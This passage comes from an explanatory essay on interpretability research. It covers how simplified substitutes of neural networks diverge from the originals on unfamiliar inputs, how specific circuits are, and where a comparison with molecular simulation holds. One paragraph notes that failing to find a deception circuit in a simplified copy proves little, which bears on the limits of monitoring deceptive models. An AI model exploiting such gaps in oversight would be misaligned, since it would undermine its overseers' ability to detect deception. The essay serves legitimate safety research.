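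The network learned to compute how deeply each bracket is nested, then look back to the most recent bracket at the right depth. Friedman and colleagues projected the vectors that control this second step onto the few directions with the most variation. With four directions, the simplified network made nearly the same predictions as the original on familiar bracket patterns. On unfamiliar patterns, the original was still almost always right, but the simplified version often disagreed with it. The leading directions seemed to capture whether a depth was odd or even but not its exact value, so depths that differ by two looked alike, much as a projection can merge two states of a molecule.

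Another simplification erred in the opposite direction, by overestimating the network. Friedman and colleagues restricted the network to the highest-scoring bracket. The simplified network matched the original well except on sequences nested more deeply than any in training, where it did slightly better. Anyone relying on the simplified network would have expected the original to succeed in some cases where it fails.

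They found a similar gap in networks trained to complete Java code. Simplified versions agreed with the original less often on JavaScript, PHP and Go than on Java. The gap was largest for a part of the network that copies earlier words, where agreement fell from 75% on Java to as low as 61% on another language. Deeper nesting in Java caused no clear gap. The networks were small, and the team simplified one part at a time.

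Later work has examined the same problem in larger models. A sparse autoencoder is a network that rewrites activations as a combination of a few directions from a large learned dictionary, which people can then try to interpret. *Geometry-Adaptive Explainer for Faithful Dictionary-Based Interpretability under Distribution Shift* (Lim, Kim and colleagues, 2026) shows that unfamiliar inputs rotate the directions the model mainly uses away from those the dictionary covers. For example, if two-dimensional activations have a mean square of 4 along one direction and 1 perpendicular to it, a one-direction summary aligned with the first direction loses 1. A summary that is 30° off loses 1 + 3 sin² 30°, or 1.75.

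Lim and colleagues correct this by rotating the dictionary, which matched or outperformed retraining it in their results. But the correction needs activations from the new inputs, which nobody has for a dangerous input that has not yet occurred.

Even on familiar inputs, the parts of a network that seem to explain a behaviour may not be specific to it. In *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, Li and Subramani (2026) looked for circuits, small sets of components that cause a behaviour, in five models on six tasks. For circuits of whole components found by one method, disabling a task's own circuit lowered accuracy by only 0.7 percentage points more than disabling another task's. Circuits of individual units were more specific, but only about 4% of the units in a typical example's circuit recurred in at least half of the examples. The circuits that two methods found for the same task overlapped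 less than those that one method found for two different tasks.

 

*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, argues that if researchers find no circuit for deception in a simplified copy of a model, they have learned only that they couldn't find one in the copy. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) argues that an explanation taken from a substitute holds for the original only if the substitute is faithful. Researchers can check this by changing a feature and observing the original model's output, but only for the inputs they try.

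### How far the comparison with molecules goes

Networks have an important advantage over molecules because researchers can test the same network that people use. Anyone with its weights can read every activation, calculate the exact probability of each next token, and rerun it from any point with one number changed. A simulated molecule can also be restarted from any saved configuration, but the simulation only approximates the real molecule.

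A person can read every number in a network without understanding its computation. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025) describes models trained with most weights set to zero so that people could follow them. Even in these models, the circuits were not fully faithful by a strict test, in which every part that supposedly doesn't matter has to be replaceable with values it takes on other inputs.

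Other parts of the analogy are weaker. A text only grows, so a model never returns to an earlier state, and there is no equilibrium in which moves and their reverses balance. A free-energy surface built from the time spent at each value of a coordinate would not have its usual meaning, and its barrier heights would not give rates. The variational principle for the committor also requires reversible motion, but shooting, weighted ensembles and one-way path sampling do not, so they carry over. The closest thing to equilibrium is the distribution of finished texts for a fixed prompt, which Dorman and colleagues biased and reweighted.

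Changing the prompt changes that distribution. In the hint experiment, the same opening sentences could lead to a wrong answer with different odds depending on whether the prompt contained the hint. A coarse-grained model fitted at one temperature has a similar problem at another. But temperature is a single number, whereas users can write anything, and some try to cause failures. Dorman and colleagues point to work by Erik Jones and colleagues that extrapolates from a small set of test prompts to many more real ones. This helps with rare prompts that resemble the tested ones, but not with a new kind of attack.

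Evolution selected proteins for minimal frustration, which is why one number can often describe their folding. No known process does the same for networks. Training selects mostly for low average error on the training examples, and a failure that occurs once in a million answers barely changes that average. The 40-direction model of reasoning shows that a few numbers can capture much of the variation, but it doesn't show that texts with the same 40 numbers are equally likely to end badly.

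A neural network may be more like the designed protein α3D, whose helices often packed in shifted positions, than like a natural protein. α3D's designers apparently did not penalise wrong structures. Safety training does penalise wrong answers, but it can directly penalise only those that come up during training.
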